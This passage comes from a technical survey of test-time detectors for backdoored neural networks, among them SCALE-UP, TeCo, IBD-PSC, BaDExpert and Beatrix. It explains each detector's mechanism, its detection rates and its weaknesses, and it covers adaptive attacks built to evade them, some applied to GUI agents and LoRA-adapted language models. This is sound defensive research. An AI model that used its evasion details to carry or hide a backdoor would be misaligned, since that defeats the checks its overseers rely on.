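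With pixel values between 0 for black and 1 for white, the detector multiplies the image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and cuts off any value above 1. It then counts how often the model's label *C* stays the same. Guo and colleagues call this share the scaled prediction consistency:

SPC(*x*) = (number of factors *n* in *S* for which *C*(*n*·*x*) = *C*(*x*)) / |*S*|, with *S* = {3, 5, 7, 9, 11}

Suppose the model labels a clean photograph "cat" and labels its five brightened copies "cat", "cat", "dog", "ship" and "ship". Two of the five copies keep the original label, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. If a photograph stamped with the trigger is labeled "horse" and all five of its copies keep that label, its score is 1, and any threshold between 0.4 and 1 separates the two photographs. Five copies allow only six different scores, which explains the ties that kept the detector from flagging inputs on GUI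 agents.

Guo and colleagues first observed the effect on CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets or ISSBA backdoor. As they brightened the images, the models' average confidence in the original label fell for clean images but stayed fairly stable for images carrying the trigger. In a model without a backdoor, it fell for both, so the effect comes from what the model has learned about the trigger and not from the trigger's appearance alone.

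To explain it, they replaced the network with kernel regression, a much simpler model that predicts by taking a weighted vote among the training images. A training image *x*ᵢ gets the weight exp(−2γ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²), where γ is a positive constant, so images similar to the input *x* count most. The proof assumes equal numbers of stamped and clean training images, and pairs each stamped image with the clean version of the same picture. Since the two differ only in the trigger area, the one whose trigger area is closer to that of the brightened input gets more weight.

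Let *t* be the value of a trigger pixel, *xᵢ* the value at the same place in the clean version, and δ = *t* − *xᵢ* the difference. Brightening turns the input's trigger pixel into *nt*. Its squared distance from the clean pixel, minus its squared distance from the stamped one, is

(*nt* − *xᵢ*)² − (*nt* − *t*)² = δ² + 2(*n* − 1)δ*t*

Guo and colleagues assume that δ*t* averages to about zero over the trigger. This leaves δ², which is positive, so the stamped training images are closer and have more weight than the clean ones. All of the stamped images' weight counts toward the target class, which therefore gets at least half of the total at every brightness.

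Each of the proof's assumptions is doubtful. The proof requires half of the training data to be poisoned, but Guo and colleagues poisoned only 5% to 10% in their experiments, although they suggest that a network which overfits to the trigger behaves in the same way. The second term does not always average out. For example, if a dark grey trigger with *t* = 0.3 sits on a bright background with *xᵢ* = 0.8, multiplying by 3 turns the trigger into 0.9. This is much closer to the background than to the original trigger, so the clean images outweigh the poisoned ones in the prediction. The proof also ignores the fact that pixel values are capped at white. It shows how a learned trigger could survive brightening in a simple model, but the evidence for SCALE-UP has to come from experiments.

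In the first tests, the version without clean images averaged an AUROC of 0.928 over six attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.905 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The weakest result, 0.763, was for an attack whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation. SCALE-UP did well on the triggers that defeat blending, with 0.918 for WaNet and 0.945 for ISSBA on CIFAR-10. It also scored 0.971 on a source-specific trigger, presumably because brightening adds no content from other classes.

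When Guo and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise instead of brightening the images, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.497 for WaNet and 0.421 for ISSBA. They suspect that noise easily disrupts faint triggers spread over the whole image.

Guo and colleagues note that SCALE-UP needs a model that has overfitted to the trigger, so it may do much worse when the attack succeeds only some of the time. In a test with 0.4% of the data poisoned, fewer than 70% of images stamped with the trigger fooled the model. The AUROC was still above 0.95 for the images that did, and above 0.8 for all stamped images. They also note that SCALE-UP can fail on simple tasks such as MNIST and GTSRB. They suspect that models overfit to the clean images in these tasks too, so the predictions for clean images also stay the same when the images are brightened.

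Scaling is also limited because pixel values can't go above white. Multiplying by 3 already turns every value above a third white, which erases the differences between bright pixels, and multiplying by 11 does the same to every value above 0.09. Hou and colleagues point out that the white square of BadNets stays white while its surroundings turn white as well, until the square can't be distinguished from them. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, traced failures on individual images and found that a Blend trigger had practically vanished from one CIFAR-10 picture at a factor of 7. Guo and colleagues had not included Blend among their six attacks. When Hou and colleagues tested SCALE-UP against Blend on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.644.

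Saturation causes false alarms as well as misses. A dark object on a light background keeps its outline when the background turns white, so the model still recognizes it. Black and white pixels do not change, so a clean image made mostly of them keeps its label. Pal and colleagues also found images that turned completely white but kept their original label, which would happen if the model assigns blank images to that class.

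Their remedy keeps only the pixels on which the prediction depends, subtracts a small constant so that the trigger starts from a lower value, and then multiplies the pixel values. Finding those pixels requires an optimization over a whole training set, so the method is better suited to searching for poisoned training data than to checking one incoming image. Hou and colleagues avoid the ceiling on pixel values by scaling the model's weights, which have no upper limit. *TED++* (2025), a later detector that works with the network's layers, cites the limited pixel range as a natural limit of SCALE-UP.

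Guo and colleagues noticed that clean images of some classes keep their labels more often than others. Their second version corrects for this with a few clean images per class, 100 in the main tests. For each class *i*, it computes the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of the clean scores and uses them to adjust the score of any input the model assigns to that class. The paper's formula subtracts μᵢ/σᵢ from the score, with an extra step that brings the two terms to a similar size, instead of using the usual (SPC − μᵢ)/σᵢ. The correction raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet.

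SCALE-UP wrongly flags clean images most often when they belong to the attacker's target class. Hou and colleagues ran it with its default settings on CIFAR-10 models with eight different backdoors. It flagged between 54% and 94% of clean images from the target class, and between 19% and 29% of those from other classes. On the BadNets model, it had an AUROC of 0.962 but flagged 29% of ordinary clean images. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the reduction is limited because SCALE-UP has only six possible scores.

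Guo and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 5% over an undefended model. They sent all copies of an image through the model together, on a graphics card with spare capacity. The model still classifies six images instead of one, so the overhead would be much larger on a busy server or for a customer who pays for each request.

### Comparing fifteen kinds of damage

TeCo (test-time corruption robustness consistency evaluation) also needs only labels. Clean images are optional and used only to set the threshold. STRIP and SCALE-UP flag an input whose prediction is too stable, whereas TeCo flags one whose prediction is stable under some kinds of corruption but changes easily under others.

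The detector uses 15 standard image corruptions in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- **Weather and light:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital effects:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity. TeCo applies the first corruption at level 1 and raises the level until the model's label changes, then records that level. If the label doesn't change at any of the five levels, it records a 6. It repeats this for every corruption and uses the standard deviation of the 15 numbers as the suspicion score.

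With only five corruptions, a clean image might lose its label at levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, which have a standard deviation of 0.49. A stamped image might lose its label at level 1 under one corruption and level 2 under another, and keep it under the other three, which are each recorded as 6. Its standard deviation is 2.23. A threshold of 1, the value suggested for defenders without clean data, flags only the stamped image.

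TeCo therefore relies on a trigger resisting some corruptions better than others. A trigger that survived every corruption at every level would get a six for each of the fifteen corruptions and a standard deviation of zero, the least suspicious score possible, so TeCo would miss it. STRIP and SCALE-UP work best on such a trigger.

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* attributes the unevenness to how few features a trigger depends on. A trigger has to be simple and repetitive for the model to learn it as a shortcut. Some corruptions mainly destroy texture, the fine detail of an image, and others mainly destroy structure, its larger shapes. The trigger survives the corruptions that spare its features and fails under the rest. A trigger made of invisible noise would be an extreme case, since blurring should erase it but a change in brightness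 need not. A clean photograph of a dog has both fur and an outline, so losing some of either makes it only somewhat harder to recognize.

The researchers also connect the unevenness to backdoor training, in which the model has to learn the right labels for clean images and the target label for stamped ones at once. While training models with three different attacks, they tracked how differently each model reacted to corruption in a stamped image and in its clean original. The difference grew as the model learned the backdoor. They did not prove that this must happen, and they leave a formal theory to future work.

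They also applied TeCo to a traffic-sign model without a backdoor, using thresholds from trojaned models, and it flagged about 55% of clean images. This result fits the explanation poorly. If clean images reacted evenly to corruption because of their rich content, they should do so in any model. The result suggests that backdoor training also changes how a model handles clean images.

The paper suggests that a high alarm rate on known clean images could show that a model has no backdoor. But it is a serious problem for someone who only wants to filter inputs, because a threshold carried over from a trojaned model could reject half of the legitimate requests to a model without a backdoor. Setting the threshold with clean images on the deployed model avoids this, but the method then loses the advantage of needing no clean data.

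In the first tests, which covered seven attacks, five datasets and four network architectures, TeCo had an average AUROC of 0.943. With a few exceptions, the results varied little between attacks. The lowest AUROC was 0.682, for BadNets on a small transformer-based network trained on CIFAR-10. Oddly, the oldest and most visible trigger was the hardest to detect. An opaque patch may survive most corruptions, which would make its flip points vary less.

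The threshold made a large difference in practice. On test sets with roughly equal numbers of clean and stamped images, the fixed threshold of 1 gave the right answer 79% of the time. A threshold based on 50 clean images raised this to about 90%. Even the best threshold, which only someone with stamped examples could find, left a high FPR in some settings. For one network on CIFAR-10, TeCo flagged an average of 12% of clean images and missed 4% of stamped ones. (The authors call the first of these figures the false acceptance rate, the reverse of Gao and colleagues' usage.)

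TeCo also did worse when the target class depended on the original class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts every label by a fixed number of places, so that class 1 becomes class 4 and class 2 becomes class 5. TeCo's average AUROC on traffic signs fell to 0.775 under this attack. The model has to recognize the original class to produce the right target, so its prediction depends on the rest of the image as well as the trigger.

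TeCo depends on using several kinds of corruption. With noise alone, its AUROC averaged over all settings was 0.78. Each of the other three groups did worse alone, with digital effects lowest at 0.54. Combining noise with any one other group raised the AUROC to about 0.90, and using all four groups raised it to 0.945. The three groups without noise reached only 0.77 together, so much of the contrast that TeCo measures seems to be between noise and the other corruptions.

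TeCo needs the most computation of the three detectors because it uses so many corruptions. For a single image, it may have to create 75 corrupted copies and make 75 extra predictions, although it stops early whenever a label changes. Using only one severity level reduces this to 15 extra predictions, and in most settings the average AUROC hardly depended on the number of levels. TeCo's developers consider the computation its main limitation and hope to find a single corruption that works as well.

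### What happened outside image classification

Researchers have since applied the three detectors to other kinds of models. The results show how much each method depends on the way image classifiers process inputs.

SCALE-UP's accuracy depends on how the model prepares its input. *STEP* (2026) tested it on a speaker-recognition model, where multiplying the signal makes the recording louder. The AUROC was 0.50 for every attack. Audio models usually adjust each recording to a standard level before processing it, which cancels the multiplication, so the model receives the same input every time. Image models usually apply one fixed adjustment to the whole dataset, which preserves differences in brightness between images. A customer who sends images to somebody else's server may not know which kind of adjustment it makes.

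STRIP transferred better, but only for the kind of trigger it was built for. On the same speaker-recognition model, it had an AUROC of almost 1 when the trigger was either of two fixed sounds added to the recording. Kou and colleagues adapted it to GUI agents and caught 93.7% of the steps with a patch trigger, at an FPR of 1.1%. For every other backdoor they tested, it caught at most 16.9% of the steps with a trigger.

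*When the World Lies* (2026) applied STRIP to world models, networks that predict how a machine's surroundings will change so that a planner can choose the next action. The detector blended each camera frame with eight clean ones and measured how similar the resulting actions were. It perfectly separated clean frames from frames with a patch trigger (AUROC 1.00). The AUROC was only 0.72 for a faint trigger added to the whole frame, because blending washed the trigger out, as Xue and colleagues had argued for photographs. The eight extra predictions at every step also took too long for real-time control. Comparing the model's internal representations instead of the actions gave the same result on the patch trigger with a fraction of the computation.

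Semantic segmentation models assign a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel, so they have no single label for a detector to monitor. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted STRIP to these models by computing an entropy for each pixel, and adapted TeCo by checking whether all the labels in the picture had changed. Neither detector was effective against the paper's attacks.

In other cases the scores separated clean and triggered inputs but ranked them in the wrong order. *STEP* found that TeCo's AUROC on the speaker-recognition model fell as low as 0.048, meaning that clean recordings almost always looked more suspicious than stamped ones. This happened because the corruptions damaged ordinary speech more than they damaged the triggers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar reversal for STRIP as a minor side result. LoRA adapters are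 small sets of extra weights that adjust a language model to a task. Whether low or high entropy indicated a backdoor depended on the task and the underlying model.

That study recommends checking the direction of the signal for every new task and type of model before reporting an AUROC. A researcher who has planted the backdoor can do this easily, but a defender has no stamped inputs to test with. The defender could flag both unusually low and unusually high scores, but would then have to divide the permitted false alarms between the two ends.

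## Detectors that alter the model and watch the prediction

A defender with white-box access can alter a copy of the model instead of the input, then check whether the predicted label changes. The original model still answers the user. As with blending and brightening, the defender hopes that the trigger will still produce the target class after changes that stop the model from recognizing ordinary inputs.

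Altering the model instead of the image leaves the trigger intact, even if it is very faint or depends on the whole image. Brightening an image can erase a trigger because pixel values can't go above white, but weights have no upper limit. The two detectors that have developed this idea furthest are IBD-PSC (2024), which multiplies some of the weights, and BaDExpert (2023), which retrains a copy of the model until it has forgotten much of its normal task.

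### Scaling the batch normalization layers

IBD-PSC, by Hou and colleagues, changes the weights of batch normalization layers, which most modern convolutional networks use to keep activations in a steady range. For an activation *a*, such a layer computes

*b* = γ(*a* − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ are the activation's mean and standard deviation, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are weights learned in training. Multiplying both γ and β by 1.5 multiplies the layer's output by 1.5. The next batch normalization layer does not cancel the increase, because after training it uses stored values of μ and σ instead of computing them from the current input.

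Hou and colleagues first tried this on ResNet-18 networks, which have 20 batch normalization layers. They scaled the last layer, then the last two, and so on, and tracked the average confidence in the label the unaltered model had predicted. In a network without a backdoor, confidence fell at almost the same rate for clean and stamped images. In networks with a BadNets, WaNet or BATT backdoor, confidence fell for clean images but hardly changed for stamped ones.

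The number of scaled layers matters because clean images keep their labels if it is too small, and some stamped images lose theirs if it is too large. When Hou and colleagues scaled all the layers of their CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC was only 0.66 for Blend and 0.22 for the label-consistent attack, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels.

IBD-PSC chooses the number with the help of 100 clean, labelled images. It scales one more layer at a time, starting from the end of the network, until the altered model misclassifies more than 60% of them. If this happens at *k* layers, the detector builds five copies of the model, with the last *k*, *k* + 1, *k* + 2, *k* + 3 and *k* + 4 layers scaled. The suspicion score is the average confidence of these copies in the original model's label *y*′:

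PSC(*x*) = (1/5) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*x*)ᵧ′, for *i* = *k*, …, *k* + 4

The copy with *i* scaled layers gives the label *y*′ a probability of *F*ᵢ(*x*)ᵧ′. The detector flags the input if the score is above 0.9. For example, if the original model labels a clean photograph "cat" and the copies give that label probabilities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is their average, 0.32, and the photograph passes. If the copies give the label of a photograph stamped with the trigger probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the score is 0.98 and the detector flags it.

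The exact factor made little difference between 1.5 and 2. Factors below 1, which shrink the activations, made detection much worse.

### Why large activations should favour the target class

Hou and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a single batch normalization layer in a trojaned network. The theorem states that scaling γ and β can make the layer's output vector *b* arbitrarily long, and that beyond some length *M* the rest of the network assigns every input to the target class. Large enough activations therefore change the predicted labels of clean inputs from other classes, while inputs stamped with the trigger keep the target label they already had.

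The proof assumes that the activations follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one for each class. Class *c* has a centre Γ*c* and a standard deviation σ*c*, and the network picks the class under which *b* is most probable. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the target class's probability minus that of class *c* is

‖*b* − Γ*c*‖² / (2σ*c*²) − ‖*b* − Γ*t*‖² / (2σ*t*²)

The trigger shifts *b* by a small amount. For the backdoor to work on every input, this difference must be positive after the shift, wherever *b* was before. When *b* is very long, the dominant term is ½(1/σ*c*² − 1/σ*t*²)‖*b*‖², which is positive only if σ*t* is greater than σ*c*. The target class must therefore have the widest distribution. But then the difference is also positive for any sufficiently long *b* without a trigger.

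In an example with one activation and two classes, the ordinary class is centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the target class is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A clean input at 3 clearly belongs to the ordinary class. Multiplying the activation by 1.5 moves it to 4.5, where the ordinary class is still about eight times as probable as the target class. Multiplying by 1.5 again moves it to 6.75, where the target class is almost twice as probable because the narrower distribution falls off faster.

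The weakest step is the requirement that the trigger work from every possible *b*. A real backdoor only has to work on images that people might submit, and the activations of those images stay within a limited range. The target class therefore doesn't need to have the widest distribution, although training may still give it the widest one.

The paper's own measurements only partly support the theorem, which implies that scaling a layer by a large enough factor should always move clean images into the target class. Hou and colleagues scaled one layer at a time by factors of up to 100,000, using three layers and four attacks. In eight of the twelve combinations, all clean images ended up in the target class, and in two others, 94% and 96% did. But scaling the fifteenth layer of the BadNets model never moved more than 29% of them there, and scaling the first layer of a model with the Adaptive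 Patch backdoor moved fewer than 1%.

The theorem also implies that clean images of the target class keep their label and cause false alarms. Most of these images did so with WaNet, but almost none did with BadNets, where the scaled copies classified them differently. The theorem is best read as a reason why scaling might work. The practical method departs from it by scaling many layers a little instead of one layer a lot.

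### What IBD-PSC detected and what it costs

The main tests used ResNet-18 networks with 10% of the training data poisoned and the same detector settings throughout. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for the seven attacks, which included BadNets, Blend, WaNet, ISSBA and BATT, ranged from 0.972 (for PhysicalBA) to 1.00. It ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 on GTSRB and from 0.97 to 1.00 on a set of larger photographs in 200 classes. Six further attacks on CIFAR-10 gave values from 0.94 to 1.00, including 0.986 for the source-specific TaCT and 0.976 for a backdoor that the attacker installed by replacing part of a trained network.

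The fixed threshold of 0.9 gives less consistent results than these figures show. On CIFAR-10 models with eight different backdoors, it flagged between 0.6% and 10.1% of clean images outside the target class. On models with no backdoor, it flagged 2% to 3% of images from CIFAR-10, 6% to 7% from GTSRB and less than 0.4% from the 200-class set. Hou and colleagues suspect that networks overfit to simple pictures such as traffic signs and stay confident when their weights change. A defender could instead set the threshold from the scores of clean images, but 100 are too few to guarantee an FPR of 1% with 95% confidence.

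Detection remained good when the attacker poisoned less of the data. With 1% poisoned, the WaNet attack fooled the model on only 29% of images carrying its trigger. IBD-PSC caught all the images that fooled the model, but it also flagged 12.9% of clean ones.

Hou and colleagues also tested their method against an attacker who knows it. They trained backdoored models to classify clean images correctly even when some layers were scaled, so that predictions on clean and stamped images would both stay stable. The AUROC remained above 0.93 except in one WaNet setting, where it fell to 0.82. Detection still worked because the detector selects the layers to scale separately for each model. It scaled the last 10 layers of an ordinary trojaned model but the last 15 of the adapted model, which included layers that the attacker had not trained against. An attacker who varied the number of scaled layers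 during training would probably be harder to catch.

In another attempt, they trained the scaled copies to be less confident about stamped images. This lowered the AUROC for BadNets to 0.88, but the model's accuracy on clean images fell to 83%, compared with 94.4% for a model without a backdoor. A stronger penalty on confidence reduced clean accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. Accuracy fell because the model had also begun to associate ordinary features with the target class.

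A trigger with several target classes is a more basic problem because the theorem relies on one class being the widest. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, found that a backdoor-removal procedure built on IBD-PSC was much less effective against such triggers.

Loading all five copies at once also takes about five times the memory of the original model. If the operator loads them one after another instead, the check takes about five times as long as a normal prediction. Hou and colleagues measured almost no delay, but they ran the copies in parallel on different machines. The operator doesn't have to store the copies on disk, because they can be recreated from the original. Since the copies differ only in their later layers, an operator could also save computation by running the earlier layers once for all of them.

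### Making a copy forget its normal task

*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) treats a trojaned model as having two abilities, recognizing ordinary images and responding to the trigger. It tries to remove the first from a copy of the model and keep the second. The resulting "backdoor expert" should agree with the original model on inputs with the trigger and disagree with it on clean ones.

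The defender takes a small clean set, 2,000 images in the main CIFAR-10 tests, and gives every image a wrong label by adding one to its class number. The defender then trains a copy of the model on these images for a single pass, which takes 16 steps with batches of 128. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, is small. In most tests, accuracy on clean images fell by about 50 percentage points while the attack success rate hardly changed. Random wrong labels worked about as well.

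The backdoor survives because the model loses it more slowly than its ability to classify ordinary images. None of the retraining images contains the trigger, so retraining mainly disrupts that ability. With a learning rate ten times higher, the model lost both, which may explain why an earlier repair method that also used wrong labels had removed the backdoor. Xie and colleagues do not prove this effect, but they cite earlier work on simplified linear models in which clean examples could be forgotten faster than poisoned ones.

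A defender can't check whether the backdoor has survived without an input stamped with the trigger, so they can only watch the accuracy on clean images and stop before it falls too far. The learning rate doesn't have to be exact. For Blend on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.992 over a tenfold range of learning rates. But other networks needed quite different values, from 10⁻⁶ for a large vision transformer to 10⁻² for a ResNet-110.

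### From two models to a decision

If the backdoor expert were perfect, the detector could reject every input to which the expert and the original model gave the same label. In practice the expert still classifies some clean images correctly, so BaDExpert uses probabilities instead of labels. It also adds a third model. The defender trains another copy of the original on the same clean images, but with their correct labels and a much higher learning rate. This weakens the backdoor and preserves most of the model's normal ability, the reverse of what happens to the expert.

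Let *y* be the original model's label for input *x*, *B* the expert's confidence in that label and *A* the confidence of the third, auxiliary model. The basic rule is to reject the input if

*A* / *B* ≤ α

where α is the threshold. Unlike most suspicion scores, this one is low for suspicious inputs. A clean image with *A* = 0.8 and *B* = 0.2 has a ratio of 4. For a stamped image, the auxiliary model might give the target label only 0.05 while the expert gives it 0.95, a ratio of about 0.05.

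Xie and colleagues justify the ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, on the condition that both models' confidences are accurate probabilities. The connection is loose even then. The lemma compares how probable the input is among clean and stamped inputs, whereas a classifier's confidence is the probability of a label once the input is given. They also acknowledge that neural networks do not guarantee accurate probabilities, and they adjusted the rule after looking at how the two confidences were distributed:

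score = min( *A* / (0.5*B*), (1 − *B*) / (0.5 − *A*) )

When *A* is 0.5 or more, a tiny positive number replaces the second denominator, so only the first term matters. On a plot with *B* on the horizontal axis and *A* on the vertical, most stamped inputs lie near the bottom right corner. The adjusted rule rejects inputs in two thin triangles that extend from this corner along the bottom and right edges. This catches stamped inputs on which one of the two models has made a mistake.

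Xie and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the first percentile of the scores on the defender's clean set, for an FPR of 1%. But both altered models have trained on those images. The auxiliary model has learned their correct labels and the expert has learned to avoid them, so these images will tend to score higher than new clean ones, and the real FPR could exceed 1%. Setting the threshold on separate clean images would avoid this. The published results do not show the problem because the researchers adjusted the threshold in each test until the FPR was exactly 1%.

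### How BaDExpert performed

The main test covered twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly with ResNet-18 networks, and averaged three runs. Five of the attacks poisoned 0.3% of the training data, six poisoned between 2% and 20%, and one, SRA, needed no poisoned data. The last two columns of the table give the share of stamped images that reached the target class, without a detector and with BaDExpert at an FPR of 1%.

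| Attack | How it works | AUROC | Success without detector | Success with BaDExpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Blend | faint overlay | 0.99 | 91.9% | 11.4% |
| Trojan | patch computed from a network's neurons | 0.99 | 99.9% | 8.4% |
| Label-consistent | patches; poisoned training images keep their labels | 0.99 | 99.9% | 10.6% |
| SIG | faint stripes; poisoned training images keep their labels | 1.00 | 82.7% | 1.6% |
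| Dynamic | pattern generated for each image | 0.99 | 99.1% | 16.3% |
| ISSBA | invisible noise that differs for each image | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.1% |
| WaNet | slight warping | 1.00 | 93.7% | 2.0% |
| BPP | coarser colours | 1.00 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| FT | overlay; attacker retrains a finished model | 1.00 | 99.5% | 4.1% |
| TrojanNN | computed patch; attacker retrains a finished model | 0.99 | 100% | 7.0% |
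| SRA | attacker replaces a strip of a finished model | 1.00 | 99.9% | 0.4% |

BaDExpert cut the attacks' average success rate from 97.2% to 5.1%. The results for Blend, label-consistent and Dynamic varied by five to seven points between runs. Even with an AUROC of 0.99, one stamped image in six could get through. ISSBA had the lowest AUROC but also one of the lowest success rates. This is possible because Xie and colleagues measured the AUROC on noisy versions of the test images and the success rates on ordinary ones. On GTSRB, seven attacks had an average success rate of 2.0% with the detector in place.

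BaDExpert needs more clean images than IBD-PSC. Its AUROC against Blend was 0.99 with 2,000 images, 0.95 with 400, 0.91 with 200 and 0.73 with 100. Against BadNets, it was still 0.999 with 100 images. Much of the drop comes from the auxiliary model, which needs enough data to relearn the normal task. A defender can replace this model with one repaired in another way. With NAD, an existing repair method, the average AUROC was 0.988, almost the same as with the standard version. Once the defender has prepared the two extra models, each input takes three predictions, compared with six for IBD-PSC.

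Backdoors that depend on the model's normal ability should be hardest for this method, because the expert loses that ability. The AUROC was 0.975 for TaCT and 0.955 for an all-to-all attack, both of which depend on an image's original class. Xie and colleagues also measured an AUROC of 0.92 on a "natural" backdoor, which is a trigger found in a model trained only on clean data. Even this trigger still worked on 95% of images after the expert had lost half its accuracy.

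They then designed an attack on BaDExpert itself. Without retraining the model, the attacker builds their own backdoor expert from the model they delivered, then searches for a new trigger to use at test time. The trigger should send images to the target class in the original model, get low confidence from the expert and cover as little of the image as possible. Averaged over several settings, BaDExpert's AUROC fell to 0.87 for a model with a BadNets backdoor and to 0.58 for one with a Blend backdoor. In the worst case, the new trigger fooled the Blend model 96.7% of the time and the AUROC was 0.36, worse than guessing.

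Xie and colleagues stress that such triggers are larger and therefore easier to notice. In the worst case, the trigger's total opacity was equivalent to about 59 fully covered pixels out of 1,024, compared with about 205 for the original Blend overlay, which covers the whole image at 20% opacity. A concentrated pattern may still be easier to see than a faint overlay, but the need to hide the trigger gives only weak protection, especially when nobody looks at the inputs.

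### Dropout, noise and networks without batch normalization

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's neurons. Developers normally use it only during training, to prevent overfitting. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, applied it to trained networks to find poisoned images in a training set. They first measured how much a network's confidence varied between runs with different neurons switched off. With the BadNets attack, confidence varied less for stamped images than for clean ones, but this difference was not reliable with the WaNet attack.

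They had more success with the drop in confidence from the undisturbed network to the disturbed one. If *P* is the undisturbed network's confidence in its own label and *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the confidences in the same label over three runs with dropout, the score is

*P* − (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃)/3

A small drop in confidence is suspicious. On CIFAR-10, dropout at a suitable rate changed the predicted labels of about 80% of clean images and almost none of the stamped ones. Nearly all the clean images that changed went to the target class, as the theorem behind IBD-PSC suggests for scaling. Li and colleagues think that training on stamped images biases the network towards that class, and that this bias determines the prediction when dropout removes the details of a clean image. On Tiny ImageNet, however, most clean images moved to a class other than the target.

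Across seven attacks, the method found an average of 99.4% of the stamped training images on CIFAR-10, 95.5% on GTSRB and 92.9% on Tiny ImageNet. It also flagged 12% to 19% of clean images. That many false alarms are tolerable when they only shrink the training set, but not when each one turns away a user.

The dropout rate would also be hard to choose at test time. Li and colleagues look for a rate at which dropout changes labels much less often in the suspicious training set than in a clean one. This works because a tenth of the training set may be poisoned. A defender who receives one input at a time has no set to compare with a clean one, and a handful of inputs with the trigger in stored traffic would not visibly affect how often labels change.

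Other researchers change the weights to judge the whole model instead of single inputs. *BAN* (2024) searches for noise that causes errors when applied to a network's neurons. In a clean model the errors spread evenly over the classes, but in a backdoored one they tend towards the target class. *CLIBE* (2024) applies a related test to text transformers. It computes a change to the weights from a few examples and checks how consistently the same change affects other texts, since the effect is more consistent in a backdoored model.

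Transformers, now also used for many image tasks, usually have layer normalization instead of batch normalization. Layer normalization recalculates the mean and spread for every input, so it would probably cancel part of any scaling in earlier layers, and IBD-PSC would need a different way to enlarge the activations. BaDExpert only needs a model that the defender can retrain. Xie and colleagues tested it on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), using about 6,000 clean images. The AUROC rounded to 1.00 for both a BadNets and a Blend backdoor, and at most 0.2% of stamped images got through. *DetectViT* leaves the transformer unaltered and reads its attention patterns during the ordinary prediction.

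## Detectors that read activations and attention

A detector can also read the activations that each layer computes during an ordinary prediction, without changing the input or the model. This requires white-box access but no extra predictions. In an image classifier, the early layers respond mostly to colours, edges and textures, and the later ones to features that distinguish the classes.

If the model labels a photograph of a cat stamped with the trigger as "dog", the photograph's activations must resemble those of dogs by the last layer. Its early activations still resemble those of other cats, because apart from the trigger it shows a cat. Its activations therefore change from layer to layer differently from those of clean dog photographs, and some trace of this difference may remain in the later layers.

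The Mahalanobis score of Xian and colleagues measures how far an input's activations in one layer are from the centre of those of all clean inputs. Beatrix (2022), TED (2023) and TED++ (2025) compare an input's activations with those of clean examples of its predicted class, and the last two do so at many layers. DetectViT (2026) uses the attention weights of vision transformers.

Activations can also expose poisoned images in a training set. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searches each class for a shift in activations that many of its training images share. A single incoming image cannot reveal such a shift. Similarly, SCAn, a detector by Tang and colleagues, needs about 50 live inputs stamped with the trigger before it works reliably, according to *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*.

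### Correlations between features

A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which responds to one kind of feature at every position in the image. The responses of one channel form a feature map. With *n* channels and *m* positions, the layer's activations make up a table *v* with *n* rows and *m* columns. Beatrix calculates its Gram matrix:

*G* = *vv*ᵀ

The entry for channels *i* and *j* is the sum of the products of their feature maps at each position. It is large if both channels respond strongly in the same places. A diagonal entry, where *i* = *j*, measures how active a single channel is.

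For example, two channels with the maps (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1) each have a diagonal entry of 5, and the entry for the pair is 0. If a trigger changes the second map to (2, 0, 1, 0), both diagonal entries stay at 5, but the entry for the pair rises to 5. A detector that measured only each channel's overall activity would miss this change.

Beatrix also uses higher-order versions of the matrix:

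*G*ᵖ = (*v*ᵖ(*v*ᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/*p*)

The powers apply to each number separately. A higher *p* gives more weight to the strongest activations. Detection stopped improving at about the fourth order, so most of the tests use orders 1 to 4. Since the matrix is symmetric, Beatrix keeps only the entries on and above the diagonal. Across the four orders, a layer with 512 channels gives about 525,000 numbers per image.

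The defender has 30 clean images per class in the main tests, far too few to estimate how so many numbers vary together. Beatrix therefore treats each number separately. For each class, it calculates the median over the clean images and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. A few extreme values affect the MAD much less than they affect a standard deviation. The normal range extends ten MADs on either side of the median. A value *s* inside the range adds nothing to the suspicion score, and a value outside adds

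(min − *s*) / min if it is too low, or (*s* − max) / max if it is too high.

For an input that the model labels "dog", Beatrix uses the normal ranges for dogs. If one of the numbers has a median of 10 and a MAD of 0.5, its normal range is 5 to 15, and a value of 18 has a deviation of 3/15, or 0.2. The input's score is the average deviation over all the numbers.

Beatrix sets its threshold at a percentile of clean images' scores. To get these scores, it repeatedly holds out some of the clean images, calculates the ranges from the rest and scores the held-out images.

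### Why Gram matrices can expose sample-specific triggers

Beatrix can detect a trigger that produces an activation pattern rare among clean images of the predicted class, even if the trigger varies from image to image or stops working when the input is blended with other images.

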